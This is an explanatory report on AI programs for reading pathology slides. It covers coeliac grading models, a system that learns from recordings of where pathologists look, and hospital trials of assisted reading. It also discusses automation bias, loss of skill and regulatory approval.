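Grading scales record expertise much more briefly. In 1999, Georg Oberhuber and colleagues published a revision of the Marsh scale for coeliac disease, usually called the Marsh-Oberhuber scale. It keeps the original order of increased lymphocytes, longer crypts and damaged villi, but splits the last stage into types 3a (villi mildly shortened), 3b (markedly shortened) and 3c (absent).

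The scale lists the structures to examine and the order in which they usually change, but it does not define where "increased" begins or where "mildly" becomes "markedly". According to Jaeckle and colleagues, pathologists use thresholds ranging from 20 to 40 lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes. A slide with 28 could therefore be type 0 for one pathologist and type 1 for another, even if both counted perfectly. Their counts may also differ, because pathologists usually estimate the ratio from a few areas they choose themselves.

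Using fewer grades improves agreement. In 2007, Gino Corazza, Vincenzo Villanacci and colleagues compared the Marsh-Oberhuber scale with a simpler one that has three abnormal grades. Kappa between pathologists rose from 0.35 to 0.55 with the simpler scale, though some of that gain came simply from merging categories.

Another option is to replace grades with measurements. Griffin, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *A feasibility study using quantitative and interpretable histological analyses of celiac disease*, note that an expert task force recommends this for drug trials, where a coarse scale could miss a small improvement. Their program, from PathAI and the drug company Eli Lilly, measures tissue areas and counts cells. They compared its measurements with the Marsh-Oberhuber types assigned by one pathologist. The share of the gut lining made up of villus surface correlated strongly with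 the type (−0.79), but the lymphocyte ratio correlated only moderately (0.44).

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scale itself explains the weaker figure. The scale records only whether lymphocytes have passed a threshold, so slides with 35 and 70 lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes are scored the same. If they are right, a program that matched the scale perfectly would lose information that a count preserves.

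### From 49 annotated patches to a diagnosis

The interpretable coeliac model that Jaeckle and colleagues published in October 2025 measures the same structures that the Marsh scale names. It works in five steps:

1. Pathologists marked structures by hand in 49 patches from 43 slides, covering five medical centres and four scanners. Each patch was about half a millimetre wide, large enough to hold several villi. The pathologists outlined 150 areas of villus lining and 759 areas of crypt lining, and marked about 37,500 enterocyte nuclei and 4,368 intraepithelial lymphocytes.
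2. A network learned from these patches to label each pixel as villus, crypt or background. Developers call this task segmentation. The network is a U-Net, which first shrinks an image to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it again to label individual pixels.
3. A second U-Net looks only inside the villi and crypts, at higher magnification, and labels lymphocytes and enterocytes.
4. The program counts the labelled pixels on the whole slide and calculates three ratios: villus area to crypt area, lymphocytes to enterocytes in the villi, and lymphocytes to enterocytes in the crypts. It corrects the cell ratios for the different sizes of the two cell types.
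5. Logistic regression turns the three ratios into a diagnosis.

Logistic regression is a weighted sum converted into a probability. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the ratios, then:

probability of coeliac disease = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃))

Jaeckle and colleagues fitted only four parameters, *a* and the three weights, to 172 slides (77 coeliac and 95 normal). The black-box model has 11 million trained parameters.

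Only the last two steps are transparent. The two U-Nets are as opaque as any other network, but their output is a coloured map of villi, crypts and cells that a pathologist can compare with the tissue. If a U-Net labels a crypt as a villus, the pathologist can see the mistake without knowing how the network made it.

The maps are rough. In cross-validation on the 49 patches, the second network found 67% of the pixels that pathologists had marked as lymphocyte, and 65% of the pixels it labelled as lymphocyte were right. Its most common error was to mistake lymphocytes for enterocytes. (Its 99% accuracy for lymphocytes means little, because they cover such a small part of the image.)

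Some of these errors cancel out in the ratios. The estimated lymphocyte ratio differed from the pathologists' count by an average of 2.8 lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes. Jaeckle and colleagues consider this acceptable because pathologists' own thresholds vary far more. But the difference is still large compared with the gap between diseased and normal slides, about 6.6 per 100. Averaging over thousands of cells should reduce random errors, but not a consistent tendency to miss lymphocytes.

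The table shows the mean ratios from the Cambridge test slides and from the PathAI program.

| Measurement | Program | Normal | Coeliac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villus area / crypt area | Jaeckle and colleagues | 2.83 | 0.91 |
| Villus area / crypt area | Griffin and colleagues | 1.54 | 0.64 |
| Lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes in villi | Jaeckle and colleagues | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes in villi | Griffin and colleagues | 20 | 31 |

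Both programs found the expected changes, but their scales differ. The PathAI program's average for normal tissue is higher than the Cambridge model's average for coeliac tissue. A pathologist who applied the usual threshold of 25 to the Cambridge numbers would call the average coeliac slide normal. The patients, slides and methods all differed. One program counted cells, while the other estimated their number from area. Each program therefore needs its own normal range for the ratio, just as different laboratories can for the same blood test.

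No single ratio is enough for a reliable diagnosis. The Cambridge lymphocyte ratios had standard deviations of 3.6 in coeliac slides and 2.8 in normal ones. If both groups followed normal distributions, a cut-off of 11 per 100 would correctly classify about 83% of coeliac slides and 88% of normal ones. Combining the ratios helps because a slide with a borderline lymphocyte count may have clearly shortened villi.

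### The price of interpretability

The interpretable model missed more coeliac slides than the black-box model, and Jaeckle and colleagues appear to have tested both on the same 613 slides. The interpretable model's test set of 88 coeliac and 525 normal slides matches the Edinburgh set once the 31 slides with other diagnoses are excluded.

The earlier figure of about 12 missed slides is an estimate from the rounded values for accuracy (96%), positive predictive value (86%) and negative predictive value (98%). For example, 12 missed slides and 12 false alarms would give predictive values of 76 / 88 = 86.4% and 513 / 525 = 97.7%. The rounded values are consistent with between 9 and 13 missed slides.

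| | Interpretable model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| Coeliac slides missed, out of 88 | 9–13 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 85–90% | 95.5% |
| False alarms, out of 525 normal slides | 12 or 13 | 12 at most |
| Slides used to train the final classifier | 172 | 3,383 |

The black-box model therefore found more cases without raising more false alarms. Chance could explain some of the gap, depending on how many slides the interpretable model missed. If it missed 13, including the same four as the black-box model, chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large (p = 0.004). If it missed only nine, chance would be a reasonable explanation (p at least 0.06).

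Even a real gap would reflect more than the effect of interpretability, because the black box was also trained on about 20 times as many slides and combined the votes of five models. More annotated patches might improve the maps, as more slides might the weights. A lower threshold would also catch more coeliac cases but cause more false alarms.

Some of the loss probably comes from reducing a slide to three averages. Suppose a fifth of the villi have 30 lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes and the rest have 8. The average is 12.4, which is below the mean for coeliac slides, but a pathologist who found the damaged part would recognise the disease. Developers could add a measure of patchiness, such as the lymphocyte ratio in the worst tenth of the tissue, and the model would remain easy to follow. Jaeckle and colleagues already suggest letting pathologists call up the patches with the highest ratios.

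The area ratio is also a crude substitute for the ratio of villus height to crypt depth, which pathologists assess. The model did not account for the angle at which the laboratory cut the tissue, which can distort both structures.

*Interpretable machine learning for coeliac disease diagnosis*, a preprint from June 2026, describes a model that measures villus length and crypt depth directly. It estimates the length of each villus by drawing a line of connected points along it, and measures the crypts separately. The estimated villus lengths had a correlation of 0.85 with experts' measurements and an average error of 13.5% after calibration. The maps of villi and crypts were also more accurate than the 2025 model's, with precision and recall of 87–90%, up from 67–80%. The diagnosis now uses the ratio of villus length to crypt depth as well as the area ratio and the lymphocyte ratio.

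The test was also harder because it used 1,357 slides from two new hospitals, one with a make of scanner absent from the training data, and included chronic inflammation and two conditions in which stomach-type tissue appears in the duodenum. Accuracy was 94.5% and the AUC was 0.982, compared with above 0.99 for the black box in Edinburgh, but the results are not directly comparable because the test sets differ.

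The model may have missed many coeliac cases despite its accuracy of 94.5%. Its positive predictive value was 92.9% and its negative predictive value was 94.7%, so about 5% of the slides it called negative were missed cases. Accuracy is an average of these two values, weighted by how many slides the model calls positive and negative. If all three figures describe the same 1,357 slides, the accuracy is so close to the negative predictive value that the model can have called only about 11% of the slides coeliac. Its sensitivity was then only about 69%, though rounding allows anything from 50% to 78%.

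The high AUC suggests that the measurements are better than this and that the threshold was too strict. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.982 would allow a sensitivity and specificity of about 93% each. A hospital would need to know which threshold the system used.

### Recording where pathologists look

Pathologists can name villi, which is why measuring them works, but they have more trouble explaining how they search a slide. In the Live Science article *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, Zhi Huang of the University of Pennsylvania compared the process to a search-and-rescue helicopter surveying the landscape before swooping in. Huang's group recorded this behaviour and trained a program on it, in a study published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in July 2026.

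*Pathology-CoT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of that study, describes recording eight pathologists while they looked for colorectal cancer in lymph nodes. They viewed 137 slides from 25 cases, for a total of 10.6 hours. The viewing software logged position and magnification about ten times a second during active navigation.

Such a log is too long and noisy for a language model, so the researchers reduced it to two kinds of action. An "inspect" was a pause of more than one second or a slow pan of more than two seconds. A "peek" was a quick zoom to full magnification. They merged overlapping views and discarded broad overviews, which left 1,521 boxes marking where the pathologists had looked closely.

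In the resulting program, Pathology-o3, a small object-detection network trained on the boxes proposes regions on a new slide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model, then describes each region and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis.

| Test | Program | Recall (sensitivity) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford slides | Pathology-o3 | 100% | 75.4% |
| Stanford slides | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | 57.8% |
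| 321 Swedish slides | Pathology-o3 | 97.6% | 69.4% |
| 321 Swedish slides | OpenAI's o3 | 82.9% | 40.2% |

Pathology-o3 missed very few cancers but raised many false alarms. The exact number is unclear because the preprint's figures conflict. The preprint reports a precision (positive predictive value) of 84.5% on the Stanford slides, which is impossible with 100% recall and 75.4% accuracy. The other models' results imply that about 37.5% of those slides contained cancer. If so, Pathology-o3's precision was about 60%, and it flagged roughly four in ten cancer-free slides. For the Swedish slides, its stated precision of 62.9% implies that half contained cancer, while o3's results imply 13%. If 13% is right, Pathology-o3's precision on those slides was about 29%.

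Wang and colleagues compared their program only with vision-language models. They left out multiple-instance learning, the approach behind the coeliac program and many others, because it processes every patch and cannot easily learn from viewing behaviour. Their results therefore suggest that guidance helps a general-purpose model, but don't show whether the guided model beats a conventional one. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance.

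The group also tried several vision-language models with and without guidance. Regions proposed by the trained network raised recall by an average of 17.9% and precision by 11.8%, almost as much as regions that a senior pathologist had viewed (19.1% and 11.9%). However, the unguided models saw only a small overview of the slide, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing any close-ups at all.

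Choosing where to look is a large part of a pathologist's skill. In *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026), pathologists answered questions from a limited set of images without seeing the rest of the slide. They were right 89.7% of the time when the images came from another pathologist's recorded path across the slide, and 34.3% of the time when the images were random close-ups of tissue.

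But a program may not need recordings to learn it. The same researchers used a dataset checked by pathologists to train a program, AdaptivePath, to find abnormal regions. Readers who saw its selections were right 82.9% of the time. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that general-purpose models that could pan and zoom on their own outperformed specialised pathology chat models trained on thousands of slides.

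### Habits or reasons?

Wang and colleagues' data provide much better evidence of where experts look than of why, although the team says they capture both. A pathologist may pause on a spot because it looks suspicious, because it is a useful example of normal tissue, or because of an interruption, and the pause looks the same in the log in each case.

Gemini wrote an explanation of why an expert would look at each region, using the region itself and any available remarks that the pathologist had made aloud. Two other pathologists checked the drafts and accepted more than 80% without changes, taking about 10 to 12 seconds for each one they accepted. They could judge whether a reason made medical sense but could not know whether it was what the first pathologist had been thinking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a draft first may also have influenced the reviewers.

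Pathology-o3's performance barely changed when the researchers showed it a pathologist's regions in reverse or random order. If the recordings captured a chain of reasoning, in which one finding leads the pathologist to look for the next, the order should have mattered. For finding cancer in lymph nodes, the useful part of the recordings seems to be the locations worth checking. Wang and colleagues caution that order may matter more in other tasks, such as grading prostate cancer.

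In an interview with the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, *对话宾大黄治* (2026), Huang describes a larger collection of about 1,028 minutes from 16 pathologists. To separate valuable experience from personal habit, Huang says, the group combines the behaviour of different pathologists to find generally useful clues. The research does not yet focus on why their habits differ. Combining many pathologists should remove individual quirks, but it would keep any habit that most of them share, such as neglecting the same part of the slide.

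Eye tracking gives a more precise record than mouse movements. *Decoding Expertise from Pathologists' Diagnostic Processes on Whole Slide Images* uses it as a possible replacement for hand-drawn outlines, which take pathologists much longer to produce. But eye tracking also shows only where someone looked.

To better understand why a pathologist paused on a region, researchers could ask immediately afterwards. They could also hide that region and see whether other pathologists change their diagnosis. If nobody does, the first pathologist probably looked there out of habit or for reassurance.

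Pathology-o3 lists the regions it viewed and what it found in each, which pathologists can check. However, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, warns that such visible steps do not necessarily show how a system reached its conclusion.

### A feature that pathologists learned from a program

Sometimes pathologists can learn from a model. In 2021, Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues at Google described a network they had trained on slides from 3,652 patients with colorectal cancer. They used the patients' survival as the label instead of a pathologist's diagnosis, so the network could find signs that pathologists had not described. In two further groups of patients, its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69. That is far from perfect, but the network's predictions added to what doctors could predict from the usual clinical and tissue findings.

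The researchers then tried to find out what accounted for the network's scores. Standard features such as tumour grade and spread to lymph nodes explained only 18% of the variation. Next, they used a second network to sort small patches into groups that looked alike, and measured how much of each group appeared on every slide. These amounts explained 73–80% of the variation.

The group most strongly linked to high-risk scores showed clumps of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost most of their resemblance to normal tissue) next to fat. People learned the pattern by studying example patches, much as Polanyi's student learned to read X-rays, and could then recognise new patches with 87.0–95.5% accuracy. The researchers did not have to describe the pattern completely in words.

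In 2023, Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues tested whether pathologists could use the pattern, now named the tumour adipose feature, on whole cases. Two pathologists scored slides from 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer at an Italian hospital. They found the feature in 120 patients, and it was widespread in 63. After adjustment for stage, patients with the feature had a death rate 1.55 times as high as those without it (95% interval 1.07–2.25). For widespread cases, the ratio was 1.87 (1.23–2.85). The pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69.

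Once pathologists can score the feature themselves, they no longer need the network, and others can test the finding with a microscope. The evidence so far comes from two readers and one hospital, and the lower end of the first interval is close to no effect. Pathologists already knew that tumours that break up into small clusters or invade deeply tend to be more dangerous, so the network may have combined familiar warning signs instead of finding an entirely new one.

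The interpretable coeliac model produced a smaller lead of this kind. The ratio of lymphocytes to enterocytes in the crypts, which pathologists don't usually consider, was also higher in coeliac patients. The study's labels were existing diagnoses, so it can't show whether counting lymphocytes in the crypts would catch cases that pathologists now miss. Researchers could test this by counting them in biopsies originally reported as normal and seeing which patients later develop the disease.

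## What happens when pathologists use these systems in hospitals

The slide-reading programs that hospitals use today mostly advise a pathologist, who makes the final diagnosis. Patients therefore depend on how accurate the pathologist is when using the program. A study in which the two read slides separately does not measure this, because pathologists may change their diagnosis when they see the program's answer.

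### Two readers who are each 90% accurate

Suppose a pathologist and a program each label the same 100 slides "cancer" or "not cancer", and each is right on 90. Their best possible joint result depends on whether they make mistakes on the same slides.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Best joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
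| Errors are independent | 81 | 18 | 1 | 99% |
| Errors always coincide | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

A pathologist using a program gets the best possible result only by choosing the right answer every time the two disagree. Suppose each alone would misread ten of 100 slides, and never the same ones. If the pathologist accepts the program's correct answer on seven of the slides they misread, and its wrong answer on two others, they get 95 right. If they accept only three correct answers and five wrong ones, they get 88 right, which is worse than the 90 either would get alone.

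If a program always makes the same errors as the pathologist using it, the two never disagree. The pathologist gets no warning about wrong diagnoses and may even feel more confident in them. A program that matches pathologists' accuracy but repeats their mistakes could therefore be less useful than a weaker program that makes different ones.

### Assisted reading in experiments

Two studies from 2021 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. In one, *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* (Ba, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 16 pathologists from 12 Chinese hospitals read 110 stomach biopsies, 50 of them malignant. Each pathologist read every slide twice, five weeks apart, and could switch on a heatmap of suspicious areas for one of the readings.

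| | Without program | With program | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.863 | 0.911 | 0.003 |
| Sensitivity | 82.8% | 90.6% | 0.010 |
| Specificity | 79.9% | 78.2% | 0.468 |
| Time per slide | 26.4 seconds | 22.7 seconds | 0.033 |

With the heatmap, the average pathologist found about four more of the 50 cancers and raised about one more false alarm. The program helped most with small or scattered cancers. On one slide where cancer cells were mixed with immune cells, the share of pathologists who gave the right diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 87.5%. Less experienced pathologists tended to improve more. Four of the 16 pathologists became slower, and they generally said the heatmap distracted them.

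Even with the program's help, the pathologists performed worse on average than the program alone. Ba and colleagues think this was mainly because the pathologists saw only the heatmap, not a score for the whole slide, so they had to decide which highlighted areas to trust.

The other early study, *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), tested Paige Prostate, a commercial program based on the "clinical-grade" system that Campanella and colleagues described in 2019. It used archived biopsies from 100 consecutive patients at a Brazilian laboratory that had played no part in developing the program. Despite the word "independent" in the title, several of the researchers worked for Paige.

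The program flagged 39 of 579 biopsy samples that two pathologists had jointly called benign. Further sections and immunohistochemistry showed cancer or a suspicious lesion in 11 of these. The findings would have changed the diagnosis or follow-up for four patients, although the cancers missed in these patients were of the lowest grade.

The pathologists in this study made their diagnoses without the program, so the study did not test assisted reading. Da Silva and colleagues estimated that using the program would cut diagnostic time by 65.5%. That is the share of samples the program called benign (379 of 579), so the estimate seems to assume that pathologists would skip those samples. The study used old slides from 100 patients, although the 2026 review by Fathima and colleagues lists it as a prospective study of 1,200 cases.

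The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes a later study in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies. Their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% when they used Paige Prostate, so they missed about 70% fewer cancers.

*Artificial intelligence-powered copilots for precision diagnosis and surgical assessment* describes a smaller experiment in which nine pathologists had to identify how the tumour was growing in 30 cases of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. With AI assistance, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 94.7% among junior pathologists and from 93.9% to 100% among senior ones. Reading time fell from about 10 seconds per case to between 6 and 7.

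### ARTICULATE PRO

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, May 2026) describes ARTICULATE PRO, an evaluation of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals. Specialist pathologists reported 1,049 of the 1,613 cases with the program's help. The University of Oxford announced the results in July in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026).

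The hospitals introduced the program in stages. Pathologists first reported 564 cases as usual. After a pilot, pathologists at two hospitals used the program as a second reader on 386 cases. They recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the program's answer and could change theirs. In the final stage, pathologists at all three hospitals reported 604 cases and could consult the program from the start.

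In the second-reader stage, pathologists changed 21 of 386 diagnoses (5.4%). Local panels judged that five of the changes (1.3% of all diagnoses) could have affected treatment or monitoring. For example, pathologists lowered the grade of one patient's cancer, which made monitoring without immediate treatment an option, but the patient chose treatment.

The program was often useful because it prompted a second look, even when its answer differed from the final one. Of the 21 changes, 19 were to the cancer's grade, and the final grade matched the program's suggestion in only nine of those. In two cases, the program suggested a higher grade than the pathologist had given, and the final grade was lower.

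The study's rules required an extra check, by a colleague or with more stains, in 142 of the 386 cases. Second opinions on that many cases might have changed some diagnoses even without the program, and the study had no comparison group to test this. It also had no independent reference standard, so the 21 changed diagnoses may not all have been improvements.

Browning and colleagues assessed the effects on workload by comparing the first stage with the last. They measured turnaround time from the specimen's arrival in the laboratory to the final report.

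| Hospital | Cases needing immunohistochemistry, before | With program | Change in mean turnaround time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |

The evidence for fewer stains is fairly strong because the drop was large at all three hospitals. The evidence for faster reports is weaker because only hospital A had a statistically significant reduction in reporting time, and other changes over the two years could have contributed. At hospital C, for example, some of the pathologists changed between the two stages.

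Using fewer stains is an improvement only if pathologists do not miss more cancers as a result. The mix of diagnoses was similar before and after, which is reassuring, but a few missed cancers could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison. Finding them would require following the patients, which the researchers did not do. The results show that hospitals can run the program in routine work without a large shift in diagnoses. They are weaker evidence for the word "safely" in the university's headline. The ISRCTN registry lists the project as a service evaluation and "neither research nor a clinical trial". Paige helped design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data.

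### The Dutch CONFIDENT trials

Two Dutch trials used comparison groups. Every two weeks, the researchers switched between ordinary reading and reading with a program.

van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, report on CONFIDENT-B, which covered 190 sets of sentinel lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer or DCIS. Pathologists used an app from the company Visiopharm for 100 of them. Whenever they found no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory added immunohistochemistry, so the trial could count what they had missed.

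The main question was how often pathologists needed these stains to find a metastasis. They needed them for 10 of 25 metastases (40%) with the app and 15 of 34 (44%) without it. But the group read without the app happened to include more large metastases, which are easy to find. After adjusting for size, the researchers calculated that the app reduced the risk of needing stains by 32%. The result therefore depends on the adjustment, which might have mattered less with random assignment.

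With the app, pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases on the ordinary slides, compared with 7 of 14 without it, though these numbers are very small. Reading took 3 minutes 41 seconds with the app and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, based on 27 timed readings by two pathologists.

Pathologists missed two micrometastases while using the app. The app had outlined part of one of them in yellow and orange, its colours for low and medium suspicion, but the pathologist probably did not check those outlines. An average slide had about seven yellow outlines, nearly all of them false alarms. A program can therefore detect a cancer without the patient benefiting. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues want to display the outlines in galleries so that pathologists can review them faster.

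*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) describes CONFIDENT-P, a trial of 82 patients with suspected prostate cancer. Immunohistochemistry use per detected cancer was 45% lower with the program. But pathologists without the program had both ordinary and immunohistochemistry slides, while those with it ordered immunohistochemistry only when they needed it or saw no cancer. Some of the reduction might have come from ordering stains on demand rather than from the program.

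The program did not save time in CONFIDENT-P. The median reading time was 139 seconds per slide with the program and 112 seconds without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pathologists were confident in their diagnoses more often when they used the program (80% compared with 56%).

| Study | Accuracy | Time | Extra stains | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
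| da Silva and colleagues | program and pathologists separately | estimated only | no | no |
| ARTICULATE PRO | changed diagnoses, no independent reference | yes | yes | no |
| CONFIDENT-B | sensitivity | yes, 27 readings | yes | no |
| CONFIDENT-P | not the main outcome | yes | yes | no |

None of the three prospective studies assigned individual patients at random.

### Following the program into an error

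Automation bias is the tendency to trust a program's advice without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured it by counting how often people gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from a program. Twenty-eight pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the program's estimate on screen.

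The program reduced the average error of the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But even a small error can matter if it puts an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. One kind of genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the same side of 25% as the program. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced a mistake in the other 38 (about 7% of all assisted estimates).

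Some of these switches may have nothing to do with the program, because people often give different estimates when they see the same image again, and nobody made a second estimate without the program's help. The program was also unreliable on about half the images, so a more reliable one would have misled people less often.

Participants had a ten-second limit on half the images. They made 19 harmful switches with the limit and 19 without it, but the resulting errors were larger with the limit, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the program's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate. More experienced participants relied on the program's estimate less.

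*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which errors could be more serious. Eight French pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without a program, in random order. The biopsies ranged from normal tissue to invasive cancer. Sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% without the program to 88.8% with it, so the pathologists missed the cancer in about 35 of 312 readings of cancerous biopsies instead of 54.

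Those 35 included five readings in which the program was wrong and the pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer without it. The program reduced missed cancers overall, but in practice some patients would have been better off if their pathologist had not used it. In all five cases, the screen showed low confidence for the program's answer. The less experienced pathologists accepted the answer anyway, sometimes changing to a much milder diagnosis, while the specialists' errors were less severe. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for low-confidence answers.

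The pathologists also agreed with one another more when they used the program, with average kappa rising from 0.62 to 0.74. Better diagnoses probably explain some of this increase, but seeing the same advice would also make their answers more alike. Second opinions could then become less useful, since two pathologists who consult the same program may make the same mistake.

One case in ARTICULATE PRO shows how expecting advice from a program can change a pathologist's behaviour. A pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area and considered ordering immunohistochemistry, but first recorded the case as benign, expecting the program to flag the area if it needed stains. The program did flag it, and the stains led to a diagnosis of low-grade cancer. The study counts this as a diagnosis changed with the program's help, although the pathologist might have ordered the stains without it.

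Pathologists in ARTICULATE PRO said the program was most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis. Over-reliance is especially risky for this use, because a pathologist who trusts a negative result may search the slide less carefully. In the second-reader stage, 11 of the 54 cases the program classified as negative had a different final diagnosis. Two were cancer, and the other nine had suspicious areas too small or unclear to diagnose, a category the program had not been trained to recognise separately.

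### Loss of skill

Pathologists who rely on a program for years might get worse at reading slides without it. The best-known measurement of such an effect comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in August 2025, and UCSF's *Editor's Pick* lists it as observational.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. Before then, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%).

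A simple calculation puts the drop at about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points (95% interval), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the two periods involved different patients, and workloads may have changed. The study lasted only about seven months, which would be a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off.

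The result may not carry over to pathology. An endoscopist has to spot a growth while moving a camera, whereas a pathologist can return to a slide and order more stains. Hospitals could test whether pathologists are losing skill by regularly giving them a set of slides to read without the program and comparing their scores over several years.

### What regulators have authorised

Regulators authorise a medical program for a particular use. When they authorise a program as an aid, they are not recognising it as equal to a pathologist. It can be a useful aid without being equal if it catches enough of the pathologist's mistakes and does not introduce too many new ones.

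In 2021, the FDA authorised the cancer-detecting part of Paige Prostate. Browning and colleagues describe the permitted use as a second read, in which the pathologist makes a diagnosis first and then checks it against the program's answer. The program also has UKCA and CE-IVD marks, which indicate that it meets the legal requirements for sale in the UK and Europe.

In ARTICULATE PRO, the reductions in stains and turnaround time came from the stage in which pathologists could see the program's output from the start. A laboratory that used the program only as a second reader would probably not get the same reductions, because its pathologists would have ordered any stains they wanted before seeing the program's output.

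Fathima and colleagues report that few systems are authorised in the United States and Europe. They name Paige Prostate and tools from the company Ibex, and describe them all as assistive. They also note that the FDA now has a way to assess planned updates to a program, through a Predetermined Change Control Plan. Visiopharm's lymph node app, which is certified under the EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, is likewise intended to assist pathologists.

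Developers and researchers often describe or propose broader uses. In a press release about the English study, Paige called its product "AI for Diagnosing Prostate Cancer", which could suggest that the program makes the diagnosis itself.

| Program | Permitted use | Broader use proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate (US) | second read | identifying patients whose slides need no full review |
| Visiopharm's app (EU) | assisting pathologists | omitting extra stains for some patients when no cancer is visible |
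| Coeliac program | none as of May 2025 | fully automated diagnosis |

The evidence for these broader uses is limited because the sensitivity estimates come from few cases. da Silva and colleagues proposed that pathologists could skip full review of some patients' slides because the program had identified all 50 patients with cancer. But the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity began at 93%, so it might miss up to 7 in every 100 patients with cancer. Visiopharm's app detected 23 of 24 micrometastases, with a confidence interval from 79% to 99.9%.

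### The coeliac program's path to approval

The coeliac program is at a much earlier stage than Paige Prostate. In their 2025 study, Jaeckle and colleagues did not test whether pathologists made better diagnoses with it.

Jaeckle (2025) writes that the group aims to win approval for the first software to "fully automate biopsy diagnosis". The group still needed a larger dataset and a prototype to test in a clinical setting, and it hoped to begin the regulatory process early in 2026.

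Jaeckle considers duodenal biopsies a comparatively low-risk place to start, because fewer than 1% contain cancer and about 86% are either normal or show coeliac disease. Still, about 140 in every 1,000 biopsies have another diagnosis, including up to ten with cancer. To automate diagnosis fully, the program would have to identify these other conditions, which it cannot yet do, or reliably refer those cases to a pathologist. Approval as a decision aid is a more modest goal, but would still require evidence that pathologists diagnose coeliac disease better or faster with the program.
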